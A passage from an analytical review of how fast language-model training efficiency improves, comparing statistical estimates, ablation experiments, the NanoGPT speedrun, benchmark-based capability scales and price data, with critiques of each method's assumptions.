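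The consequences for a five-year scenario are very different. The last column below shows the share of growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, that would come from better methods if training compute grew fivefold a year.

| Halving time | Source | Efficiency gain after five years | Share from better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | Slow end, conference version | about 7× | 19% |
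| 14 months | Slow end, preprint | about 20× | 27% |
| 8 months | Headline estimate | about 180× | 39% |
| 5 months | Fast end, preprint | about 4,000× | 51% |
| 2 months | Fast end, conference version | about 1 billion× | 72% |

After five years, the fast and slow cases differ by a factor of about 200 with the preprint's interval and about 160 million with the conference interval. Rounding also matters at the fast end, because the unrounded limit of 1.7 months would give a gain of about 40 billion times.

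Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the extremely fast values, so the study supports a slow scenario with a halving time near 22 months much better than a fast one with a halving time of two months. Both intervals also concern the average rate up to 2023. The rate from 2026 to 2031 could fall outside either range even if researchers knew that average exactly.

### Compute, the transformer and Chinchilla

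At the estimated rate, improvements in pre-training methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so better methods account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithms account for 5–40% of performance gains. Unlike their other figure, this one measures how much each factor lowered the predicted loss between particular pairs of models. The result depends on whether one adds the newer methods before or after the extra compute and data, so they averaged over every possible order, a technique called Shapley values. Newer methods account for about 41% of the improvement from a recurrent network of 2012 (an older design that reads text one token at a time) to an improved one of 2016, but only 5% of the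 improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-2 in 2019. Those last two models are a year apart, which left little time for new methods, while parameters and data both grew a great deal.

The share of progress due to better methods fell over time, but that doesn't mean innovation slowed. In *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, a news article from MIT CSAIL, where some of the team worked, Besiroglu says they prefer the explanation that methods improved at a roughly constant rate while compute grew faster. To test whether the pace changed, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cut-off. Progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they have few models from before that year. They acknowledge that the test could miss smaller changes.

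The study estimated the transformer's contribution by letting the equation lower the loss of every transformer by a fixed percentage, which came out at 4.6%. Because loss falls slowly as compute grows, an older design would need about 7 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, with a 95% interval of 3 to 46. That factor equals nearly two years of average progress and about a fifth of the total gain from methods. The conference version puts it at 9.6. Hernandez and Brown had found a much larger saving in translation, where a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute.

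Chinchilla scaling is a rule for dividing a compute budget between parameters and training data, named after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained with it. Developers had previously followed a rule that favoured larger models and less data. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues calculated that the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of 4 for one the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. In its summary of the preprint, Epoch AI equates the change to 8 to 16 months of progress.

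In the conference version the savings shrink to factors of 1.25 and 1.6, equivalent to only about three to five months of progress at one halving every eight months. Whether Chinchilla is an example of a large jump in efficiency therefore depends on which version the number comes from. In both versions the saving grows with the size of the model, so a single efficiency factor cannot describe it.

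### Separating methods from scale

Newer language models usually have both better methods and more compute. To separate the two effects, researchers need exceptions, such as small recent models and large old ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are hard to separate because methods and compute grew together, but they respond that many different equations give similar rates of algorithmic progress.

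The exception was an equation that used total compute in place of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of roughly one to five months. The researchers had good reasons to reject it, because it ignores the need to balance parameters and data and its prediction errors were about fifteen times larger.

Training data is hard to define because some models train on the same text several times. Ho and colleagues normally count only the size of the dataset. When they counted every repetition and dropped models for which they lacked this information, the median halving time fell to 3.5 months. When they kept those models and assumed they had trained on their data once, it was 9.1 months. They consider the results broadly consistent because the intervals overlap widely, but a scenario using the first median would have a five-year gain of about 145,000-fold, compared with about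 100-fold for the second.

Ho and colleagues also made a simpler check that needs no scaling law. They took a well-known model and looked for later ones that reached similar perplexity with less compute. In the preprint, three comparisons gave halving times of 6, 7 and 15 months. In the conference version, two comparisons gave 12 and 17 months, both longer than the upper end of the preferred equation's 90% interval. Ho and colleagues rely on the regression because few models match closely enough to compare and the result depends on the starting model. Still, the direct comparisons do not support a halving time of two or three months.

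### One rate for every scale

In the equation, each year brings the same proportional saving for a tiny model as for a huge one. Ho and colleagues doubt that this holds over long periods. They found no single gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, in their data, although few early researchers trained models large enough to reveal one. Some older networks also beat transformers at small scale, so a full set of modern methods might do little for a very small model.

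To address this problem, the researchers tested equations in which the scaling exponents change over time. Equations that allowed progress only through the exponents predicted about as poorly as those with no progress at all. When the equations allowed both changing exponents and a constant yearly improvement, the constant improvement accounted for most of the gain.

This test provides little evidence about the largest models, because about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly 4,000 times the top of that range. Researchers who retrained old and new methods side by side have since challenged the idea that algorithmic progress has a single rate.

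### Old tests and missing stages

The three tests let Ho and colleagues compare models across a decade, but a lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles is only loosely related to a model's ability to do useful work. Changes in the training text can also be mistaken for better algorithms. In one experiment they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a model's training data cut its perplexity on a Wikipedia test from 8.27 to 5.59 with the same amount of training.

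They reply that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, more than changes in testing procedures are likely to shift it in a typical year. They also adjusted for differences in vocabulary size and got a halving time of 8.0 months. The reply is persuasive for gradual changes but less so for sudden ones, since the Wikipedia experiment lowered perplexity by 32%, equivalent to more than three years of progress at their rate. They expect such effects in only a few models, however.

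Besides leaving out post-training, Ho and colleagues excluded models trained by distillation, because these scale differently. The eight-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast a follower can catch up by learning from a leader's outputs.

Ho and colleagues do not say that the rate will continue. Progress could slow if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or speed up as investment grows. The 2026 OECD and GO-Science scenarios that still rely on the historical trend therefore need a further reason to assume that researchers will keep finding improvements as quickly as they did before 2023.

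## Controlled experiments that retrain old and new methods

Experimenters can retrain models and change one thing at a time, whereas researchers who work from published records have to separate the effects of design, data and compute statistically. In an ablation, experimenters replace a single innovation in a modern model with the older method and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. In a scaling experiment, they train an old and a new design at several sizes and compare how quickly each improves with compute. Published records rarely allow either comparison, because developers seldom train abandoned designs with modern amounts of compute.

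Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran the most thorough experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they released in November 2025 and have since revised. They wanted to know which methods produced the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had inferred from published models.

### Removing innovations one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters. They compared how much compute each version needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every altered version could reach.

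| Newer method | Older method | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before the attention step | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler rule | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
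| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

These savings do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together (activation, normalisation, word order and schedule), the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results predicted 3.55 times. Replacing an older kind of network with the modern transformer reduced compute 7.9-fold, compared with a predicted 21.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that methods from the same period suit each other. An old method would probably perform worse in a modern model than it did in a model of its own period, so swapping methods one by one exaggerates the value of each change.

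The 1.33 figure is uncertain because it comes from curves fitted to many runs, and individual runs give 2.7. Even so, a scenario writer who multiplies the gains announced in separate papers will overestimate the total. Gundlach and colleagues also found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains than later comparisons do.

Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from the literature for innovations that are hard to test in a tiny model. They put the saving from mixtures of experts at about 2-fold. A poor tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, can raise training costs by 68%. For data, one study claims a 10-fold gain from its own collection but puts most common web collections within a factor of three of each other. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that everything they left out of the ablations adds less than 10-fold. This brings the total to below 100-fold,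 which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

### Training old and new designs at several sizes

To look for the missing gain, they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the recurrent design that language researchers commonly used before 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers, on the same web text. They then fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute C:

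loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−a)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid. The exponent a measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and it was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. The LSTM needed less than 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but about 26 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so later refinements changed the exponent very little.

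The other large scale-dependent innovation is the switch to Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute it saves from published formulas instead of training models. For a run of 10²³ FLOP, the earlier rule from Kaplan and colleagues gives about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla formula gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. Switching saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed about 3.4-fold at 10²² and about 7-fold at 10²³.

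In the latest version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the measured and borrowed gains total 3,360-fold when extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023. The transformer and Chinchilla scaling provide 88% of this, measured in orders of magnitude, and everything else contributes a factor of only about 2.6. The first version had a total of 6,930-fold. The conference abstract still gives that figure, with close to 90% from scale-dependent innovations.

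The total is also very sensitive to the slopes. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP unchanged, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold. Over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, those totals are equivalent to 1.8× and 2.6× a year, compared with 2.1× for the central figure.

This range includes 22,000, but the two totals may not cover the same period. Ho and colleagues gave 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues compare it with gains since 2012. A halving time of eight months would compound to about 93,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, so the experiments may leave more of the statistical estimate unexplained than the comparison with 22,000 suggests.

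### How the reference method changes the rate

With the two power laws it is possible to calculate how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with compute C. The ratio is

G(C) = k × C^γ, where γ = 0.093/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39

and k is a constant. With the fitted values, G is about 90 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 7,900 at 10²³ FLOP. The designs are the same in both cases, and only the amount of compute has changed.

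If training compute grows g-fold a year, G grows by a factor of g^γ a year even when nobody invents anything:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Efficiency growth measured against the LSTM | Measured against the same transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.87× | none |
| 2× | 1.31× | none |
| No growth | none | none |

For the same models in the first row, an analyst would report steady exponential progress using the LSTM as the reference method, but no progress using the transformer. Progress measured against the LSTM would slow if compute growth slowed and stop if compute stopped growing. A laboratory limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would gain 90-fold once, when it adopted the transformer, and nothing afterwards.

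This makes it easy to double-count progress when calculating effective compute. In the first row, effective compute grows 9.3-fold a year in LSTM units (5 × 1.87) and 5-fold in transformer units. Either rate is correct if the writer converts effective compute into performance using the curve for the same architecture. Applying the LSTM rate to a curve for modern transformers counts the same improvement twice.

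Statistical studies usually assume that the slope stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one measure of capability, assumes that better algorithms raise capability equally at every level of compute, and leaves a changing slope for future work. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, doubts that the problem seriously affects Ho and colleagues' estimate. The commenter reasons that their data after 2018 include models of many sizes from different dates, so if later models were no better at equal compute, the fitted equation should show no progress. The commenter concedes that the result is very noisy.

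### A test of methods in two small models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which mainly help large models. Their co-author Josephson ran the earlier test on a small GPT-2 that the OECD cites. The team trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and measured how quickly a model using each method matched an unmodified one. On this measure, a value below 1 means that the method needed more compute than the unmodified model.

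| Method | Their classification | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (faster use of chip memory) | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (less memory when running) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
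| Sparse attention (each token consults fewer others) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting chips cannot stop all algorithmic progress, because some methods help even in small models. That conclusion is sound, but the results do not show that these gains are independent of scale. The combined gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the same methods would bring little or nothing at the frontier. The training runs were also short, at 50,000 steps, while the full model needs about 600,000.

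The evidence for compute-dependent methods is even weaker, because neither beat the unmodified model. The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both methods reached a lower minimum loss than the unmodified model, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1, but the paper reports 0.93 and 0.96.

For older innovations, Sanderson and colleagues relied on published comparisons. These gave larger estimates for the compute-dependent group, 20- to 50-fold for the transformer and 7- to 11-fold for mixtures of experts. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1, so it also reflects the effect of every other difference between those two models.

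### A contest with fixed data and size

Gundlach later looked for evidence that did not depend on his own choice of innovations. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), he used the records of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that has run since 2024. Entrants race to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a set loss on a fixed collection of text using eight H100 chips. The organisers keep the code and training curves of every record. Because the data and model size are fixed, changes in either cannot explain the improvement between records.

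Gundlach estimates that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year, a halving time of nearly 18 months. Almost all of the gain came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the chips added a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest, but the contest's starting code was already highly optimised. In the title, "dark energy" means scale-dependent gains, which a contest at one small size cannot detect.

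The yearly rate depends heavily on the start date. Gundlach treats the contest as repeating the progress made since GPT-2 in 2019, so he spreads a gain of roughly 30-fold over seven years. Contestants achieved that gain in about two years, which would make the rate more than fivefold a year. Starting in 2019 is reasonable if they mostly applied ideas that had accumulated since then, but it would understate the current pace if they mostly invented new ones.

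Gundlach compares his result with a figure from the first version of the earlier paper, a 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. He calls the two suspiciously close. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the arrival of the transformer, before the period that the contest represents. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the earlier experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain and the contest implies 6.77-fold. Some winning tricks may work only at this size or on this test, as the contest's founder has warned about a few of them. Gundlach also thinks it likely that his team's experiments missed some innovations.

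Forethought used the same first-version figures to separate out the effect of growing compute. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rises 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP, doubling about every 13 months. Gundlach's rate of 1.58-fold a year is slower, with a doubling every 18 months, because he spreads the same 155-fold gain over eleven years instead of eight. Forethought notes that almost all of the gain at fixed compute comes from replacing the LSTM, and that the doubling time would be far longer without it.

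Forethought also argues that the role of scale may have been understated by Gundlach and colleagues, who treat mixtures of experts as a constant 2-fold saving. Of two later studies, one estimated a 7-fold saving at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the saving grows with compute. If so, mixtures of experts are another major innovation since 2017 whose benefit depends on scale.

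This would make a government cap on the size of training runs more effective than the usual threefold yearly rate implies, because efficiency would improve more slowly for developers below the cap. Forethought argues that if each new level of compute makes different methods useful, past progress at small scale is a poor guide for forecasting what researchers could find at a much larger fixed scale, where progress could be faster.

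### Data and other explanations

Better data is the main rival explanation for the gains that ablations don't account for. Beren (2025) argues for this explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he sees signs that architectural changes have recently begun to matter more. An experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by combining seven model designs with seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. It trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold.

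The newest design with the newest data improved on the 2019 pair by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The gains therefore overlap, as they did in the ablations, although the experimenters consider them mostly independent.

The experimenters doubt that the advantage of data would be as large at the frontier. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully selected text, whereas a large one can make use of poorer text and may lose more from repeating a small collection. They add that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests of small models cannot measure. The advantage also depends on the benchmark, because text selected for its educational content helps most on the kinds of questions it answers and would do less to lower loss on ordinary prose.

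Byrnes offers a broader breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He separates five kinds of change:

- Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, he thinks these have added about 10-fold at most since 2018, or roughly 30% a year.
- Methods that let models handle long texts. He considers them important but cannot quantify them.
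- Optimisation for particular chips and training setups, which has a ceiling because a chip cannot be more than fully used.
- Better data, including text written by experts and the outputs of larger models.
- Changes such as training on human feedback and long reasoning, which he doesn't think efficiency describes well.

As a check, he considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tasks for $73 instead of about $43,000. He attributes the 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware (6-fold), the learning algorithm (5-fold), optimisation (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). He chose these factors to multiply to 600 and measured none separately. He also says he wrote the essay quickly and is not an expert on the subject.

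Commenters disputed several of the boundaries. One argued that training for reasoning counts as efficiency, because it lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it. The same commenter thought synthetic data belongs with algorithms, since better algorithms produce it. These objections seem right for a scenario writer who cares about performance on useful tasks, and they mean there is no single correct way to separate "data" from "algorithms".

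Another commenter listed more than a dozen methods in recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues never tested. One of the researchers replied that the paper covers only innovations from 2012 to early 2023, the period of the estimate they set out to explain. The reply is fair, but it means that their 88% does not measure what has driven progress since then.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the statistical study, accepts much of the criticism. He thinks scale-dependent innovations help explain why measured progress has been so fast, and that they make nearly all existing estimates, including his own, misleading. But he isn't convinced that they explain enough of the measured progress. His own guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year (80% range 2× to 50×), far above the paper's original 2.23×. He also points out that models improved over the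 preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods would have brought little extra gain, so he thinks better data is a more likely cause.

### From small experiments to frontier models

Ho also has reservations about the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers with at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP and their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷, then extended the curves to 10²³. Even that is well short of the real frontier. Their estimate of frontier compute in 2025, 2 × 10²³ FLOP, follows the trend for notable models in general, and Meta had already used 190 times as much for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The curves fit the small models very closely, but that doesn't show that the slopes stay the same over another five or six orders of magnitude.

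The transformer's slope is better established than the LSTM's, since another team obtained similar exponents for transformers, between 0.092 and 0.106, and there is much less work on how LSTMs scale. Training settings clearly affect the results. Removing dropout, a standard safeguard against memorising the training data, cut the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings at larger sizes could narrow the gap or even change its slope. An earlier study of speech models supports their finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs. Other studies found little difference in slope between several pairs of architectures, which fits Gundlach and colleagues' view that architectures rarely differ in slope.

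Small experiments are better evidence about the refinements made after 2017. If the slopes of 0.089 and 0.093 held, the combined saving from the four later components would rise only from about 1.1-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP to 2.2-fold at 10²³. But the models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and rotary encoding, for example, was meant for longer texts. The saving could therefore be larger in a model that processes whole documents.

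There is therefore good evidence that a single efficiency factor cannot hold at every scale, and that the methods tested bring modest gains in small models. The evidence is much weaker on the exact size of the gain at the frontier. MIT FutureTech is suitably cautious in the summary of its paper, writing that compute scaling "may" drive apparent algorithmic progress.

There is no comparable experiment for post-training. Forethought expects reinforcement learning for reasoning to be scale-dependent, because a model must already solve some problems before it can learn from its successes, and small models seem to stop improving earlier. It found no study that measures how the saving varies with compute. Such a study would be difficult to design, since the result also depends on every earlier stage of training and on whether the new skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

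## Evidence from released models and their prices

Without such experiments, most of what outsiders know about the effect of post-training comes from models that companies have released since 2023. To estimate a rate from these models, researchers need each one's release date, training compute and a measure of its capability. Only the release date is easy to find. Most leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and outside estimates mostly leave out post-training. Capability is hard to track over several years because the best models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly.

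### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Anson Ho and four co-authors from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind addressed the short life of benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is again an S-shaped function from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope (α) of 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%. Harder benchmarks separate the two models more clearly. Every model in the data was scored on at least four benchmarks, and the overlap lets the team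 compare models that have no benchmark in common.

The capability of the best available model rose by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The evidence for that change is suggestive at best, because the method used to detect it also found accelerations in 38% of simulated records that contained none.

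To get from capability to efficiency, the Rosetta team used a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year and k stays the same, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To estimate k, the team needed models that differed in size but used the same methods and data. Only three families of four models each, all from Meta, had enough public data.

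| Family used to estimate k | k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | 1× to 50× across families |

The central estimate of 6× a year is therefore an average over model families whose estimates differ by a factor of five. The team is more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. The estimate also depends on the method. When the team followed the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, the rate was 9×. When it estimated k from all models at once, the rate fell to about 3×, but this approach attributes some of the gains from newer methods to compute. A simple regression of capability on compute and release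 date gave 20×.

The figure for Δb describes frontier progress. The team estimates that better methods and data would add about 0.3 units a year even if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 units when compute grows too. At those rates, capability in a scenario with no growth in training compute would still rise at a little over half its recent pace. This assumes that methods help equally at every scale, which the controlled experiments give reason to doubt.

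As a check, the team looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It sorted models into bands of capability 0.3 units wide and fitted a trend through the successive records for lowest compute in each band. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two fastest results, 300× and 400×, come from bands that share two-thirds of their width, so they are not independent. The bands are also wide enough that, at the average value of k, a model at the top of a band would need about six times as much compute as one at the bottom even if both used the same methods.

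Short gaps between releases can also distort estimates of yearly progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to a yearly factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The team considers the direct check less reliable than its main method for reasons like this.

### Following the cheapest model at each level

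Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the direct comparison as its main method. Scher is on the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks.

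Scher set thresholds at every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 65. For each threshold, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. At a threshold of 30, for example, five models set such records between December 2024 and September 2025, and compute on the fitted line falls 17-fold a year.

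The median slope is 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16×. Scher also took a weighted average, giving more weight to thresholds he trusted and none to those of 50 and above, where he had very few models. That average is 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

The higher figure depends heavily on the threshold of 45, where the required compute falls 30,000-fold a year, a rate extrapolated from less than seven months of releases. Without that threshold, the weighted average drops from 57× to about 25×, while the median barely changes. The thresholds also overlap, since a model that passes 45 has passed all the lower ones. The lines for every threshold from 30 to 50 end on the same day in September 2025, so an unusually efficient model released that day could have steepened them all.

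Single models also affect the slope at other thresholds. At 10, where only three models set records, removing one can change the slope from 70× a year to as little as 1.2× or as much as 10 million×. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models lacked either compute estimates or scores. The fall in compute at these thresholds is therefore measured from GPT-4's training compute, even though an earlier and smaller model could have reached them, which makes the fall look too steep. Scher partly offset this by giving less weight to the thresholds of 5, 10 and 15.

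One commenter argued that the result came mainly from models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with very large amounts of compute. Scher removed both models and got a weighted average of 44× and an unchanged median of 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter also suggested treating catching up with an inefficient leader and catching up with an efficient one as separate quantities, which still seems right to me because a single average describes neither.

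Commenters also pointed out that newer models are more likely to have been trained towards the benchmarks, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with extra computation on each answer. Scher agreed that the benchmark problem is an important limitation. His overall estimate for catch-up is 20× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 200×. One commenter expected somewhat slower progress but agreed that 3× is too low for catch-up. Both made forecasts for the end of September 2026, so anyone with current compute estimates can now check them, unless changes to the index have made the scores incomparable.

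### Why followers gain more than leaders

Distillation helps a developer catch up but does little to advance the frontier. In Epoch AI's example, a developer whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP can use distillation to reproduce the resulting model with less compute, but not to train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP.

It is unclear how much of the measured rate comes from distillation. The Rosetta team excluded distilled models from its main estimate. Including them lowered the rate from 6× to 5×, while one would expect an increase if distillation drove the result. But the team could not identify every distilled model, because developers often don't disclose distillation. Scher sees no reason to exclude distilled models from a measure of catch-up, since followers will normally have access to existing models. Including them is reasonable for a scenario about how quickly capabilities spread,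 unless its leaders keep their best models private.

Better data has a similar effect. Developers spend heavily on text and exercises that target the tasks they want models to do well, and a follower can generate some of this material with a leader's model. This data may save much more compute on those tasks than on others.

Training towards benchmarks can exaggerate progress even when nothing useful has improved. Older models are at a particular disadvantage on Scher's index because it includes tasks that require using tools, which almost nobody was training models to do two years earlier. The Rosetta team checked for this problem by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with benchmarks that they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported ones. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it is equivalent to doubling training compute at the average k.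 If benchmark training had produced all of it over two years, correcting for it would lower a rate of 6× a year to about 4×.

A comparison over a longer period gives a slower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year from the way scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models.

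### The gain from reasoning models

The tenfold gain that Ho and Berg attribute to early reasoning models applies to benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and MATH (competition math problems). Epoch AI says the improvement is as large as the transformer's, at least on some benchmarks. Both tests have answers that are easy to check, which suits reinforcement learning, so the result does not show a tenfold gain on writing or open-ended work.

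The tenfold gain in post-training is also a single jump, and a scenario writer has to decide whether to expect another. Spread over two years, it adds a factor of about 3.2 a year. Multiplying this by the 2.8× estimated for pre-training gives roughly 9× a year, close to Ho's guess of 10× for all training. The multiplication is crude because gains from different methods often overlap, but a steady trend in pre-training and one large advance in post-training could together produce the faster rates measured since 2023. Without another such advance, or steady improvement in reasoning methods, the combined rate would fall back towards 3× a year.

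Reasoning also raises the cost of running a model. Scher compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer one used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher when it reasoned before answering. But it cost more to run, because its price per token was similar and it wrote many more tokens. The two had performed about equally before post-training, which suggests that the saving in compute came mainly from pre-training and the higher scores from reasoning.

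In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across the market. The cost of running the model that held a benchmark's record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, they attribute roughly half of the improvement in scores to more expensive runs. They based that estimate on 53 observations of models that offered the best value at their release. For the seven record-setting models alone, adjusting for price made no difference, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

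### What prices add

Prices are public even when training compute is secret. To find what it cost to run a benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price on offer, taken from archived web pages from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where the logit stretches scores near 0% and 100%, and β₂ measures how fast the price changes at a constant score. To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the analysis with open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. Finally, they divided by the yearly improvement in hardware.

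| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, adjusted for hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4× to 11.5×) | 4.6× (2.2× to 9.6×) | 3.2× (1.5× to 6.8×) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3× to 25.9×) | 4.7× (1.9× to 11.3×) | 3.3× (1.4× to 7.9×) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 4.7× (0.7× to 32.2×) | too few models | too few models |

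The ranges are 90% intervals, and the last column is the basis for their estimate that algorithmic progress reduces prices about 3-fold a year. The hardware adjustment is slightly inconsistent with their source. They divided by 1.43, as if the same hardware performance became 30% cheaper each year, but the source reports that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, a factor of 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.5× and 3.6×.

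The choice of models matters more. The table covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond was 0.85×, which means the price of a given score rose slightly. They suggest that developers of the other models had other goals, such as speed. The 3× estimate therefore describes the best offers on the market, and the typical model may have improved much less.

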